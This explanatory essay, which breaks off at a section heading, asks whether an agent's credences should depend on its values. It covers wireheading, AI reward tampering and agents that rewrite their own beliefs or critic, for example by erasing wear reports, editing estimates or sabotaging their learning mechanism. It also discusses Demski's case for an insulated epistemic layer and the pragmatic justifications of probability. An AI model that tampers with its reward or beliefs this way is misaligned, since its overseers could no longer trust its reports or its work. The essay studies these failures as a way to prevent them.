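# Should an agent's beliefs depend on what it values? Wireheading and the justification of probabilities

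## What credences, utilities and wireheading are

Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that forms beliefs about its situation and chooses actions based on what it wants. People are agents, and on a generous reading so are firms and some computer programs. The usual theory of rational choice divides an agent's mind into beliefs about how things are and values that rank how things might turn out. The agent combines the two when it acts. Whether the beliefs should depend in any way on the values is a question for formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, and for agent foundations, which studies what an idealised reasoner would be like, especially one that can alter its own workings.

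Most people would say without much thought that an agent's beliefs should not depend on its values, since wanting a bridge to hold does not strengthen it. The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* points out that we tend to see beliefs as more objective than values, and to think that only beliefs can be right or wrong, but that the reason for separating the two is less obvious than it feels. Values might still bear on what an agent should believe, because beliefs take effort to form, have effects of their own, and arguably exist to guide action.

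### Credence, utility and expected utility

A *credence* is the probability that an agent gives to a proposition, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Probabilism is the doctrine that an agent's credences at any one time ought to obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. These credences break the rules because six is an even number. Probabilism rules out such combinations but puts little constraint on how confident an agent should be in any single proposition.

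A *utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the agent's own values. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about.

Suppose an agent looks after a pump. Its credence that the pump will fail is 0.3, a failure would mean a loss of 100, and a repair costs 10 and prevents the failure. If the agent waits and the pump holds, nothing is lost. Then:

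- Waiting: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 = −30
- Repairing: −10

So the agent should repair. If its credence in failure is *p*, waiting has an expected utility of −100*p*, and repairing is better whenever *p* is greater than 0.1.

That threshold comes entirely from the utilities. If a failure cost 1,000, the threshold would drop to 0.01, and a sensible agent would repair even a pump it thought almost certain to hold. The higher cost would change the agent's action but not its credence, which depends on the evidence. In this example, an error in the credence does harm only if it puts the credence on the wrong side of the threshold. At the original failure cost of 100, credences of 0.3 and 0.9 both lead to repair. A credence of 0.05 leads to waiting, and if pumps in this condition really fail three times in ten, waiting costs 30 on average, while a repair would have cost 10.

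We can also judge a credence without considering how anyone acted on it. A *scoring rule* is a formula that assigns a credence a penalty once the truth is known, so lower scores are better. The best-known one, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The credence of 0.3 that the pump will fail scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the pump fails and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if it holds.

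The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that an agent expects its own credence to score best. With a credence of 0.3, the agent expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reported 0 instead, because 0 would be good news, it would expect a penalty of 0.30. These calculations don't include the loss of 100 or the repair bill of 10, so an error about the pump counts exactly as much as an equal error about the age of its paint.

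### Wireheading, from rats to reward signals

The term *wireheading* goes back to rat experiments that Olds and Milner (1954) described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The discovery was partly luck. According to the memoir of James Olds in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the experimenter was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through a wire in the brain of a rat moving around an open field. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to wherever it had received the last burst. The laboratory then built a box in which a rat could switch on the current itself. Nobody established exactly where the tip of the first electrode was, though X-ray images put it in or near the septal area, as *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* records.

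*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. Each time a rat in the box stepped on a pedal, it got a shock to the brain lasting at most half a second, and no other reward. With the current off, rats hit the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, they pressed it 200 times an hour or more, and as many as 7,000 times at the most sensitive brain sites. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. In another set-up, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks to get the brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure to get a meal.

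The story has become slightly exaggerated. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats forgot even to eat and sleep, but the rat with the 26-hour record did eventually sleep. The effect also depended on where the electrodes were placed. Olds found that animals with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down a great deal when they had the pedal all day, as though they had had enough. The central finding has held up, however. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, describes rats that prefer the stimulation to food and water.

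A rat's reward signal normally accompanies food, water and mates, but the wire raises the signal without supplying any of them. More generally, wireheading means raising a signal or estimate of success without achieving what it is meant to measure.

The idea applies most directly to reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards for its actions and adjusts itself to collect more. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program will try to win, but a much more capable one could instead alter its sensors to always report the maximum reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on this tile can replace every later reward with a number of about 10<sup>16</sup>,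 which is more than any amount of ordinary play could earn.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove the general point under simple assumptions. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that some act of tampering is always available and always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. Then tampering now beats working now by at least 1 − *r* (0.2 if *r* is 0.8), however much the agent cares about the future. An agent that works today can at best tamper from tomorrow on, so it never makes up today's lost reward. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and few real agents have a perfect and permanent cheat within reach. But it shows that the incentive to tamper comes from maximising an observed reward and doesn't require ill will.

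Africa and Ting also distinguish wireheading from the broader category of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits any flaw in how its reward is specified. A maintenance program that earns a point for every repair might hack its reward by replacing parts that still work. It would be wireheading only if it interfered with the meter. Everitt and colleagues further distinguish between changing the function that computes the reward and changing the information that goes into it. In the pump example, the program could do the first by rewriting the code that awards the points, or the second by short-circuiting the sensor so that the panel always shows green, but the pump would still fail with probability 0.3.

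Everitt and Hutter contrast the program that maximises observed reward with one that ranks its moves by the board positions it expects them to produce. The second program gains nothing from a doctored sensor, because a false report of a win is not a winning position. But it relies on its beliefs about the board, which are also part of its machinery.

### When an agent tampers with its own beliefs

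Tomasik (2014), in an essay on whether animals and artificial agents would wirehead, points out that an agent whose rewards depend on its beliefs could fake the reward by changing those beliefs, without any false signal from outside. People find this hard to do directly. For example, someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that they are lying on a beach. But people can do it indirectly, such as by turning to a favourite news source in the hope that it will debunk an awkward fact. A program that can rewrite its own memory might be able to change its beliefs directly.

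Suppose the agent in the pump example can also erase the reports of wear from its memory, at no cost, and then wait. After the erasure, its credence in a failure will be 0. The expected utility of this option therefore depends on whether it is calculated with the agent's credences from before or after the erasure.

| Action | Expected utility by the beliefs held before acting | Expected utility by the beliefs held after acting |
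|---|---|---|
| Wait | −30 | −30 |
| Repair | −10 | −10 |
| Erase the reports, then wait | −30 | 0 |

An agent that chooses by the middle column will repair the pump. One that chooses by the right-hand column will erase the reports, expecting to lose nothing but losing 30 on average. Tomasik suggests that the difference between agents that wirehead and agents that do not is roughly whether they judge an action by their beliefs before or after taking it. The forum post *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* makes the same contrast in its title, since an agent that maximises perceived utility would rather believe falsely that it had reached its goals than reach them.

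If an agent foresees the erasure and works out its effects, judging those effects by its present beliefs removes the temptation. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and allows that an agent might still corrupt its beliefs by accident. It is less clear how judging by present beliefs would help an agent that learns by trial and error, strengthening whatever habits of thought came before a good result. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a 2019 essay on how learners turn feedback into better strategies, raises a similar worry.

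An agent can hold a false belief without wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) extends the example of the rat's pedal to agents that can tamper with their own observations. Hibbard remarks that an agent with a bad model of the world will fail in much simpler ways, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The pump agent makes an ordinary mistake if it misreads a gauge, but it wireheads if it drops its credence to 0 because 0 looks better.

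In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) sketch an agent with two subsystems. The first aims only at accurate beliefs. The second uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing, and may try to fool the first if it becomes much more capable. Demski and Garrabrant concede that real agents are unlikely to divide so cleanly into parts with their own goals, but the sketch is still useful because it names the places where values might influence beliefs. The *epistemic layer* is the part of an agent that forms beliefs and is corrected only for accuracy. The *instrumental layer* is the part that chooses actions by their expected utility. *Insulation* is the design rule that the instrumental layer may use the epistemic layer's beliefs but may not alter them.

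### What "independent of consequences" can mean

Someone who says that beliefs should be independent of consequences could have any of three questions in mind, and the answers need not agree.

May an agent's values affect the answer it reaches? Suppose two agents have the same wear reports and background knowledge, but only one would have to pay for the repair. If that agent reaches a credence of 0.05 and the other reaches 0.3, only because of the bill, then the first agent's values have affected its answer.

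An agent's values may affect which questions it studies, since no agent has time to form a careful credence about everything. An agent might spend the afternoon on the wear reports and no time on the age of the paint because a failure would reduce its utility by 100 and faded paint wouldn't reduce it at all. Its credence of 0.3 may still be based entirely on the reports.

A *pragmatic justification* defends a way of forming beliefs by its usefulness for decisions. Whether usefulness justifies having probabilities at all is a separate question from what any particular credence should be. A thermometer, for example, is useful to a cook because its reading doesn't depend on how soon the cook wants to eat. Similarly, one could hold that probabilities matter only for making decisions and still hold that the size of the repair bill should not affect whether a credence is 0.3 or 0.05.

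### Three positions

The insulation view holds that an agent should have an epistemic layer whose credences are judged only by their accuracy, and that its instrumental layer may use those credences but not change them. The agent uses its values when deciding what to do, as with the threshold of 0.1 in the pump case.

On the pragmatic view, the only justification for having probabilities is that they help an agent choose well. The credence of 0.3 is justified by the choices it supports, such as paying 10 to avoid an expected loss of 30.

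Those who treat beliefs as decisions say that adopting a credence is an act and should be judged, like any other act, by its expected utility. On this view, accuracy matters only as far as it leads to good results, and an agent should adopt an inaccurate credence if doing so would lead to better results.

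## The case for keeping values out of beliefs

The most detailed argument for keeping values out of beliefs is about how agents learn. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that an agent probably can't learn to act well unless one part of it forms beliefs without regard to what the rest is trying to achieve. He doesn't like this conclusion and isn't very confident in it. He labels the essay "slightly crazy" at the start and describes its central claims as conjecture. The argument is still a good starting point because it doesn't assume that accurate beliefs are valuable for their own sake. Demski starts with an agent that only wants to do well and asks what it would need in order to improve.

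### Why predictions are easier to correct than actions

*Credit assignment* is the problem of using feedback on how well an agent is doing to work out which parts of its strategy to change to make it better. A strategy has many interacting parts, such as rules or the connections in a neural network.

This is fairly easy for an agent that can test whole strategies separately. A chess program can play a thousand games with one strategy and a thousand with another, then keep the one that won more often. Demski's essay is about agents that have to learn while they act, without restarting. Such an agent might take the decisive action at step 12 and see the payoff at step 32, after nineteen other actions that may or may not have mattered.

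Demski claims that to learn anything, an agent needs to know a direction in which it could change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. Machine-learning researchers call this a *gradient*. Predictions come with a gradient because the agent can score every possible prediction against the same outcome, without having to wonder what would have happened if it had predicted something else. Suppose the agent in the pump example leaves the pump alone, with a credence of 0.3 that it will fail. If the pump fails, the credence should have been higher, and the Brier score shows how strong the correction should be. Raising the credence by 0.01 would have cut the penalty by about 0.014. If the pump holds, lowering the credence by 0.01 would have cut the penalty by about 0.006. When three pumps in ten fail, the corrections balance at a credence of exactly 0.3 (0.3 × 0.014 = 0.7 × 0.006).

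Now suppose the agent repaired the pump and lost 10. If the pump would otherwise have failed, the repair saved 90, and if not, it wasted 10. The agent can't tell which, because it never sees what the pump would have done without the repair. An agent that learns to act doesn't know which of its earlier actions led to a result, or what other actions would have led to, so it can't tell whether the result was good. Demski gives the example of a company that earned 100,000 in a quarter and can't decide from that number alone whether to reward or punish its chief executive.

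A model lets an agent work out what caused an outcome and estimate the results of actions it didn't take. Most companies know enough about their business to trace a fall in profit to poor quality, high production costs, or a recession unrelated to their strategy. A pump agent with a credence of 0.3 can compare a loss of 10 with an expected loss of 30, although it experiences only one of the two options. Demski concludes that learning to act has to happen in two stages. The agent first learns to predict how well things will go, then uses those predictions to evaluate its actions.

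The correction covers only what the agent observes, so an agent that repaired every worn pump would learn nothing more about how often worn pumps fail.

Demski considers evolution as a possible counterexample. Evolution improves strategies without any model, because reproductive success grades each genome directly. But an animal can't use these grades to learn during its own life, since the grading works by killing it. Someone who runs artificial evolution on a computer has to decide which programs survive, so the grades must come from somewhere else.

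### Actor-critic learning

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning keep the two stages apart. The *actor* picks actions, and the *critic* is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come. Researchers usually describe these methods as model-free because nothing in them predicts what the world will look like. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that the critic does make predictions, though only about future reward.

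Suppose worn pumps take weeks to fail and the actor currently repairs half of them at random. After long experience, the critic's estimate for a worn pump will be −20, halfway between −10 for repairing and −30 for waiting.

- If the actor repairs the pump, it loses 10 at once, and the critic's estimate for a repaired pump is 0. The total of −10 is 10 better than the estimate of −20, so the method makes repairs more likely.
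- If the actor waits, it loses nothing at first, but the critic's estimate for a neglected pump is −30. This is 10 worse than −20, so the method makes waiting less likely, weeks before any pump breaks.

When the pump finally fails or holds, the outcome corrects the critic, which in turn corrects the actor. The actor affects which outcomes the critic learns from, but it normally cannot rewrite the critic's estimates.

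Suppose we now let the actor change the critic's estimate for a neglected pump to 0. If the actor happens to try this, the estimate will jump from −20 to 0, an apparent gain of 20, twice the gain from a repair. The method will then make the actor more likely to edit the critic. Later failures will push the estimate back down, but the actor can edit it again.

Judging by present beliefs protects an agent that plans, but it is not a simple remedy here, because by the time the critic evaluates the edit, the edit has already changed the critic.

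An agent that plans might tamper with its own correction deliberately, as well as by accident. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers an agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it, while a simple mechanism keeps adjusting the agent's desires to fit the rewards it receives. If the agent understood this arrangement, it could foresee that its desires would change, making it less likely to get what it wants now. By default, it would therefore try to sabotage the mechanism.

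The same post gives a reason to think that wireheading isn't inevitable. The mechanism changes the agent's desires only when a reward differs from what the agent predicted. Children learn that sweets bring a certain pleasure. When they later learn that the pleasure comes with certain signals in the brain, they don't start craving the signals, because the sweets already predict the pleasure. The post therefore argues that agents of this kind will probably want reward as one thing among many, if at all. By the same reasoning, a pump agent that had learned to value working pumps might never come to want to edit its critic. But this is weak protection for an agent that learns by trying things out, since a single lucky edit would produce the kind of surprise that changes its desires.

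### The parasites in Holland's economy

Demski cites a precedent from early machine learning. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on *classifier systems*, programs made up of many small rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the action usually includes posting a message that can trigger other rules. Holland wanted the rules to form a kind of economy in which useful ones would prosper.

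Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, explains how the payments work. Every rule has a number called its strength. When a rule's condition is met, it bids a small fraction of its strength, and more specific rules bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders become active and pay their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them. Any reward from the environment goes to the rules active when it arrives. Credit therefore moves back one link each time a chain of rules runs, so a rule that acts *n* steps before the reward normally gets credit only after about *n* runs.

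For example, suppose one rule opens up the pump and posts a message that triggers a second rule, which replaces the worn part. The second rule bids 10, which goes to the first. If the first rule bid 6 to become active, its strength rises by a net 4.

According to Demski, this scheme failed because of parasites, rules that accumulated credit by triggering useful rules without contributing anything themselves. The problem proved hard to solve.

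Holland was more optimistic. He considers a parasite that posts the right message without doing the work that goes with it, such as a rule that posts "the pump is open" when it is still shut. The rule that replaces the part also requires the pump to be open, so it often stays inactive. The parasite then pays its bid, receives nothing, and loses strength until it can no longer compete. But Holland leaves aside what he calls a "more interesting case", in which the parasite and the useful rule are active at the same time. In the simplest version of his algorithm, all the rules that sent a suitable message share the payment equally, so the parasite and the rule that opens the pump would each get 5. Since the useful rule paid 6 to become active, it would lose strength until its bid fell to 5. If the two rules were equally specific, the parasite would end up as strong as the useful rule.

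Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame a related flaw. Many of Holland's rules are active at once and share the reward, so a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action made things worse. Their own economy, Hayek, avoids this flaw by having small programs bid for sole control of the whole problem. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its moves, keeps any reward they earn, and then receives the next winner's bid. Hayek learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed 8 blocks at most. When Baum and Durdanovic changed the rules so that some transactions created money, the system exploited this and left the hard problems unsolved.

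Hayek is evidence that a learning system can keep parasites out without a separate layer devoted to accuracy. Each bid served as an estimate of what a position was worth, and a program that bid too much lost its own money. However, this worked only because the programs couldn't change the rules of payment. Hayek also worked on separate puzzles, each ending in a clear reward, which is much easier than learning over the single continuous life that Demski has in mind.

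Later classifier systems came closer to Demski's design. Bull reports in *Learning Classifier Systems* that people found it hard to get Holland's full system to perform as he had envisaged. In 1995 Wilson introduced a version called XCS, which judges a rule by how accurately it predicts its payoff, not by how large the payoff is. (Holland's own first implementation, in 1978, had done something similar.) XCS rates a rule highly if it predicts a payoff of 0 and always gets 0, and poorly if it predicts 1,000 but gets nothing half the time. It then uses the rules' predictions to choose actions. Being active near a large payoff no longer helps a rule unless it predicted that payoff correctly. Bull describes XCS's results in a number of areas as impressive, though this doesn't prove that separating a rule's accuracy from the size of its payoff was the only way to fix the problem.

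Most researchers now train neural networks by backpropagation, which *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. But it needs a measure of error to start from, which an agent that is learning to act doesn't have.

### When a belief judges itself

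We can work through the corruption exactly in the pump example. Suppose the agent may adopt any credence *q* that the pump will fail, and that it then takes whichever action looks better by that credence. Repairing is worth −10 and waiting looks to be worth −100*q*. Judged by *q* itself, the agent's prospects are therefore worth:

max(−10, −100*q*)

If *q* is above 0.1, the agent repairs the pump and the value is −10. If *q* is below 0.1, the agent waits, and the value rises towards 0 as *q* falls. An agent that picks the credence under which its prospects look best will pick 0 and expect no loss. It would pick 0 regardless of the wear reports, whether three pumps in ten failed or ninety-nine in a hundred did.

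| Credence adopted | Resulting action | Value judged by the adopted credence | Value judged by the earlier credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | 0 | −30 |
| 0.05 | Wait | −5 | −30 |
| 0.3 | Repair | −10 | −10 |
| 0.9 | Repair | −10 | −10 |

Adopting a credence of 0 therefore has the same result as erasing the wear reports. On average, the agent ends up 20 worse off than if it had repaired the pump, but it thinks it is 10 better off.

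The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because the expected utility of any one action is a straight line when plotted against *q*. If the agent picks the best action at each *q*, its expected utility follows the highest of these lines, which is greatest at one end or the other. So an agent that evaluates each credence using that same credence can always become certain and do at least as well by its own estimate. Its utilities determine which outcome it becomes certain of. If an insurer paid 500 for every failure, the same agent would convince itself that the pump was going to fail.

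The same thing happens without utilities. Suppose the agent cares only about accuracy and picks the credence *q* with the lowest expected Brier score, again calculated using *q* itself. The expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.21 at a credence of 0.3 and 0 at a credence of 0 or 1, so this agent would also become certain. In both cases, the failure comes from using the new belief to evaluate that same belief.

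If the agent uses its old credence of 0.3 to calculate the expected Brier score of each credence, 0.3 does best because the score is proper. The actual outcome can also determine the score. If the agent has adopted a credence of 0 and the pump fails, the penalty is 1, whatever the agent expected. If the agent instead uses its old credence to compare expected utilities, it can rule out 0 and 0.05 in the table, but it has no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.9, since both lead to a repair. So in this example the utilities can protect the agent from harmful errors without making its credence accurate.

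Demski ends up with two layers because judging thoughts by their usefulness is circular. An agent needs a model to find out which of its thoughts are useful, but the model is itself a large part of the agent's thinking, so the agent would need to find out whether the model is useful too. Observation offers a way out because it can correct predictions directly. Demski writes that we therefore "seem doomed" to build agents with an "incorruptible" epistemic system, which then supplies the gradients for the instrumental part. If the epistemic system were not insulated, the instrumental part could alter it to make itself look good.

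### Can an agent learn to act without a model?

The step most open to challenge is the claim that an agent needs a model to learn how to act. Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, appear to learn without one. In their simplest form, they treat every reward as if all the actions before it helped cause it. A positive reward makes those actions more likely, and a negative reward makes them less likely. This credits many actions that had nothing to do with the result, but the mistakes should cancel out in the long run. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares this to a company that can't tell whether its chief executive deserves a bonus, so it pays out a fixed share of whatever it earned.

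Suppose an agent repairs 500 worn pumps, at a total cost of 5,000, and leaves another 500 alone. About 150 of the neglected pumps fail, at a total cost of 15,000. Waiting is therefore penalized three times as heavily as repairing, and the agent gradually learns to repair without ever forming a credence that a pump will fail. On any single day it may learn the wrong lesson, because a sensible repair still counts slightly against repairing, while waiting isn't penalized at all if the pump happens not to fail.

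In the comments on the essay, a reader gave REINFORCE as an example of learning with only one level, saying it works reasonably well but needs more experience. Demski at first disagreed. REINFORCE usually divides time into episodes, such as single games, and assumes that nothing in one episode affects the rewards in another. Demski argued that this assumption is a very simple model the designer has built in.

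The reader then described a version without episodes, in which each reward affects all earlier actions, but older ones less. Demski first thought this was also a fixed model, and a rather bad one. On reflection, though, he thought the fading influence could express how much the agent cares about distant rewards, in which case REINFORCE would solve the credit assignment problem without restrictive assumptions about the world. He called it a plausible counterexample, but allowed that it might still depend on some properties of the environment.

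The revised essay takes back part of this concession. The mistakes seem to cancel out only if the agent gets into the same situation over and over, a condition known as *ergodicity*. An agent with a thousand similar pumps comes close to meeting this condition, but one that has to make a single decision about a dam does not. Demski allows that real life might eventually repeat itself, but he thinks this would take far too long to be useful. He says he isn't sure which assumptions the mathematics requires, and asks specialists to correct him.

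The objection weakens the case for insulation, because if an agent can learn to act without a model, learning doesn't strictly require an epistemic layer. But REINFORCE avoids corrupt beliefs only because it has no beliefs, and it could still learn to tamper with its reward signal. Most agents with few chances to learn from failure would have to grade their actions with a model, and any agent that does so still needs to keep the part being graded from rewriting the model. Demski's argument is therefore a better reason to protect a model than to think every learner must have one.

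### What the protected layer does, and what it costs

At one point the essay describes the two-layer design as two agents in one, with one maximising utility and the other maximising accuracy. Another reader objected that an ordinary predictor just follows a fixed procedure that tends to improve its predictions, and doesn't look for ways to be accurate. Demski agreed and said he had been too dramatic. He had meant an agent on top of machinery that isn't an agent. The machinery follows a gradient towards accuracy but doesn't plan ahead to become more accurate.

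The clarification matters because a predictor that planned for accuracy might have its own goals in the world. After a pump fails, the machinery Demski describes would raise its credence that similar pumps will fail. A predictor that made plans, however, might notice that a sabotaged pump is very easy to predict.

Demski also accepted in the comments that insulation could be a matter of degree. An instrumental layer with any influence over beliefs can corrupt them if it is capable and persistent enough. The practical aim is therefore to allow as much useful influence as possible while making corruption difficult. He suggests that people may work like this, since we can slant our beliefs but can't fully choose them. Giving the epistemic layer access to the instrumental layer's plans would also help. For example, a predictor that had access to a plan to hide the wear reports could allow for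 the missing reports.

This still leaves the two main complaints that *The Credit Assignment Problem* makes against its own conclusion. First, an agent with limited attention and computing power needs its values to help decide what to predict, but this influence risks corruption. Second, the design may not *tile*, meaning an agent built this way might want to remove the protected layer from its later selves, since that layer serves accuracy and the agent wants utility. Both complaints are open to dispute and are discussed again below.

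Demski also regrets that the design uses beliefs to justify actions but gives no independent reason to have beliefs. He finds classical decision theory more satisfying on this point because the complete class theorem derives probabilities from the wish to make good choices.

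## The case that probabilities are justified by their usefulness

People who hold the pragmatic view start, as Demski would have liked to, with an agent that has goals but no prior commitment to having beliefs. They try to show that such an agent needs probabilities to choose well. The classic arguments, which involve bets, preferences and strategies, make a good case for having some probabilities or other, but they give no reason why the probabilities should be accurate. A more recent argument does give a reason, as long as the agent doesn't know in advance what it will use its beliefs for.

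### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent's credences determine the prices at which it will bet. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in a proposition will pay 40 for a ticket that pays 100 if the proposition is true, and will also sell such a ticket for 40.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 that the pump will fail and 0.7 that it will hold. These add up to 1.1, although exactly one of the two will happen. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 40 that pays 100 if the pump fails, and a ticket for 70 that pays 100 if it holds. The agent pays 110 and gets back 100, so it loses 10 either way. If its credences had been 0.3 and 0.5, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the agent for 80 and collected 100.

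The trick doesn't work against credences of 0.3 and 0.7. By these credences, every bet at the agent's prices has an expected value of zero, and so does any collection of those bets. A collection that lost money in both cases would have a negative expected value, so no such collection exists.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave this argument alongside a second one that uses a scoring rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both lead to the same standard of coherence. De Finetti's scoring rule was quadratic, like the Brier score. With credences of 0.4 and 0.7, the agent's total Brier penalty is 0.85 if the pump fails and 0.25 if it holds. Credences of 0.35 and 0.65 would have given lower totals, 0.845 and 0.245. If the credences add up to 1, no alternative lowers the total penalty in both cases.

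The betting version is weak as a pragmatic justification, since an agent that never meets a bookmaker loses nothing. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, argues that belief isn't the same as willingness to bet, and that an agent has no purely practical reason to make its real decisions consistent with imaginary ones. Many philosophers instead take a Dutch book to illustrate an inconsistency in the agent's opinions. In the example, the agent values a guaranteed 100 at 110. That may well be a fault, but on this view it would be one whether or not it harmed the agent.

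### Savage's representation theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not rely on a bookmaker. It begins with an agent's preferences between acts. Savage defines an act as anything that determines which outcome the agent gets in each possible state of the world. Waiting, for example, gives a loss of 100 in the state where the pump fails and no loss in the state where it holds.

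Savage's main assumptions about the preferences are:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers.
- The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state.
- If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would still do so if the prize were different.
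- We can divide the states so finely, for example by adding a long series of coin tosses, that changing an act's outcome in any one piece never reverses a strict preference.

Savage proved from these and two more technical assumptions that the agent chooses as if it had a single set of probabilities for the states and a utility for each outcome, and always took the act with the highest expected utility.

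We can work out the agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets, without asking what it believes. Suppose it must choose between winning a prize if the pump fails and winning the same prize if one of its tickets is drawn in a 100-ticket lottery. If it prefers the bet on the pump when it holds 29 tickets, but prefers the lottery when it holds 31, its credence that the pump will fail must lie between 0.29 and 0.31. A lottery with more tickets would narrow this range.

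The theorem gives an agent a reason to have probabilities only if the agent has a reason to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The usual practical argument for the first assumption is the money pump. Someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla, and vanilla to strawberry might pay a little for each swap and end up with the flavour they started with. *Complete Class* points out that the loss needn't be money, since a person who keeps switching flavours never gets any ice cream. But the argument assumes that the person won't notice they are going round in circles and, like the Dutch book, depends on a scenario that may never arise.

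### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald, also a statistician, proved the first complete class theorems in the 1940s. They begin with a table that shows how good each strategy is in each state. The agent has no probabilities for the states, but it won't use a strategy if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Statisticians call a strategy *admissible* if no other strategy beats it in this way. A set of strategies is a *complete class* if, for every strategy outside the set, some strategy in the set beats it in this way.

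By the theorem, if there are finitely many states and actions, every admissible strategy has the highest expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the states. For example, suppose the pump agent can also apply a patch that costs 6 and reduces the damage from a failure to 54.

| Strategy | Utility if the pump holds | Utility if the pump fails | Credences in failure that recommend it |
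|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Repair | −10 | −10 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Patch | −6 | −60 | None |
| Toss a coin to decide between waiting and repairing | −5 | −55 | 0.1 only |

Neither waiting nor repairing beats the patch in both states, because the patch is better than repairing if the pump holds and better than waiting if it fails. Yet the patch is never the best option, whatever the agent's credence that the pump will fail. It is better than repairing only if that credence is below about 0.07, and better than waiting only if it is above about 0.13. The coin toss does better on average than the patch whether the pump holds or fails, so an agent can see that the patch is a bad idea without any opinion about the pump.

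Now suppose a better patch costs 3 and reduces the damage to 27, so its utility is −3 if the pump holds and −30 if it fails. No mixture of waiting and repairing does as well in both cases. To lose no more than 3 on average if the pump holds, an agent would have to wait at least 70% of the time, and it would then lose at least 73 on average if the pump fails. As the theorem implies, the patch has the highest expected utility for some credences, namely credences in failure between about 0.04 and 0.26.

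The general proof is easiest to picture with two states. We plot each strategy as a point, with its utility if the pump holds on the horizontal axis and its utility if the pump fails on the vertical axis. Mixing strategies at random fills in the area between the points. An admissible strategy lies on the upper-right edge of this area, because any point above it and to its right would be better in both states. The area has no dents, so we can draw a straight line through the strategy's point that leaves the whole area on one side. The slope of the line shows how much weight the agent must give one state relative to the other for this strategy to be best. If we scale these weights to add up to 1, they are probabilities.

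Without the better patch, part of the edge is the straight line between repairing and waiting. Moving from repairing to waiting gains 10 if the pump holds and loses 90 if it fails. The gain and loss balance when holding has weight 0.9 and failing has weight 0.1, so the slope gives the familiar threshold of 0.1.

Some of the probabilities may have to be zero. A reader of *Complete Class* gave the example of someone who predicts a coin toss under a squared-error penalty and always says the chance of heads is 0. No other prediction does as well if the coin lands tails, so the strategy is admissible, but it is best only for someone whose credence in heads is exactly 0. Conversely, any strategy that is best under probabilities that are all above zero is admissible.

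Demski prefers this argument to Dutch book arguments because it gives the agent a way to improve its choices, whereas a Dutch book takes the agent's money. The argument is circular because it uses mixed strategies, which already involve probabilities. To remove the circularity, he suggests treating the coin tosses as part of the state of the world, though he only sketches how this would work.

Even so, the theorem proves less about beliefs than it may seem to. Another reader objected that it shows only that we can describe a good strategy as maximising expected utility, not that an agent has to find it that way. Demski basically agreed. The proof also works if we replace the states with people and let each person rank the options. The weights then represent how much each person's interests count, rather than credences.

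More importantly for wishful thinking, waiting is admissible. No other choice does better if the pump holds, so an agent that always waits passes Wald's test however many wear reports it receives. We can describe it as having a low credence in failure that the reports never change. The theorem gives the agent a reason to act on some probability of failure, but no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.05.

### What a credence is worth when the decision is unknown

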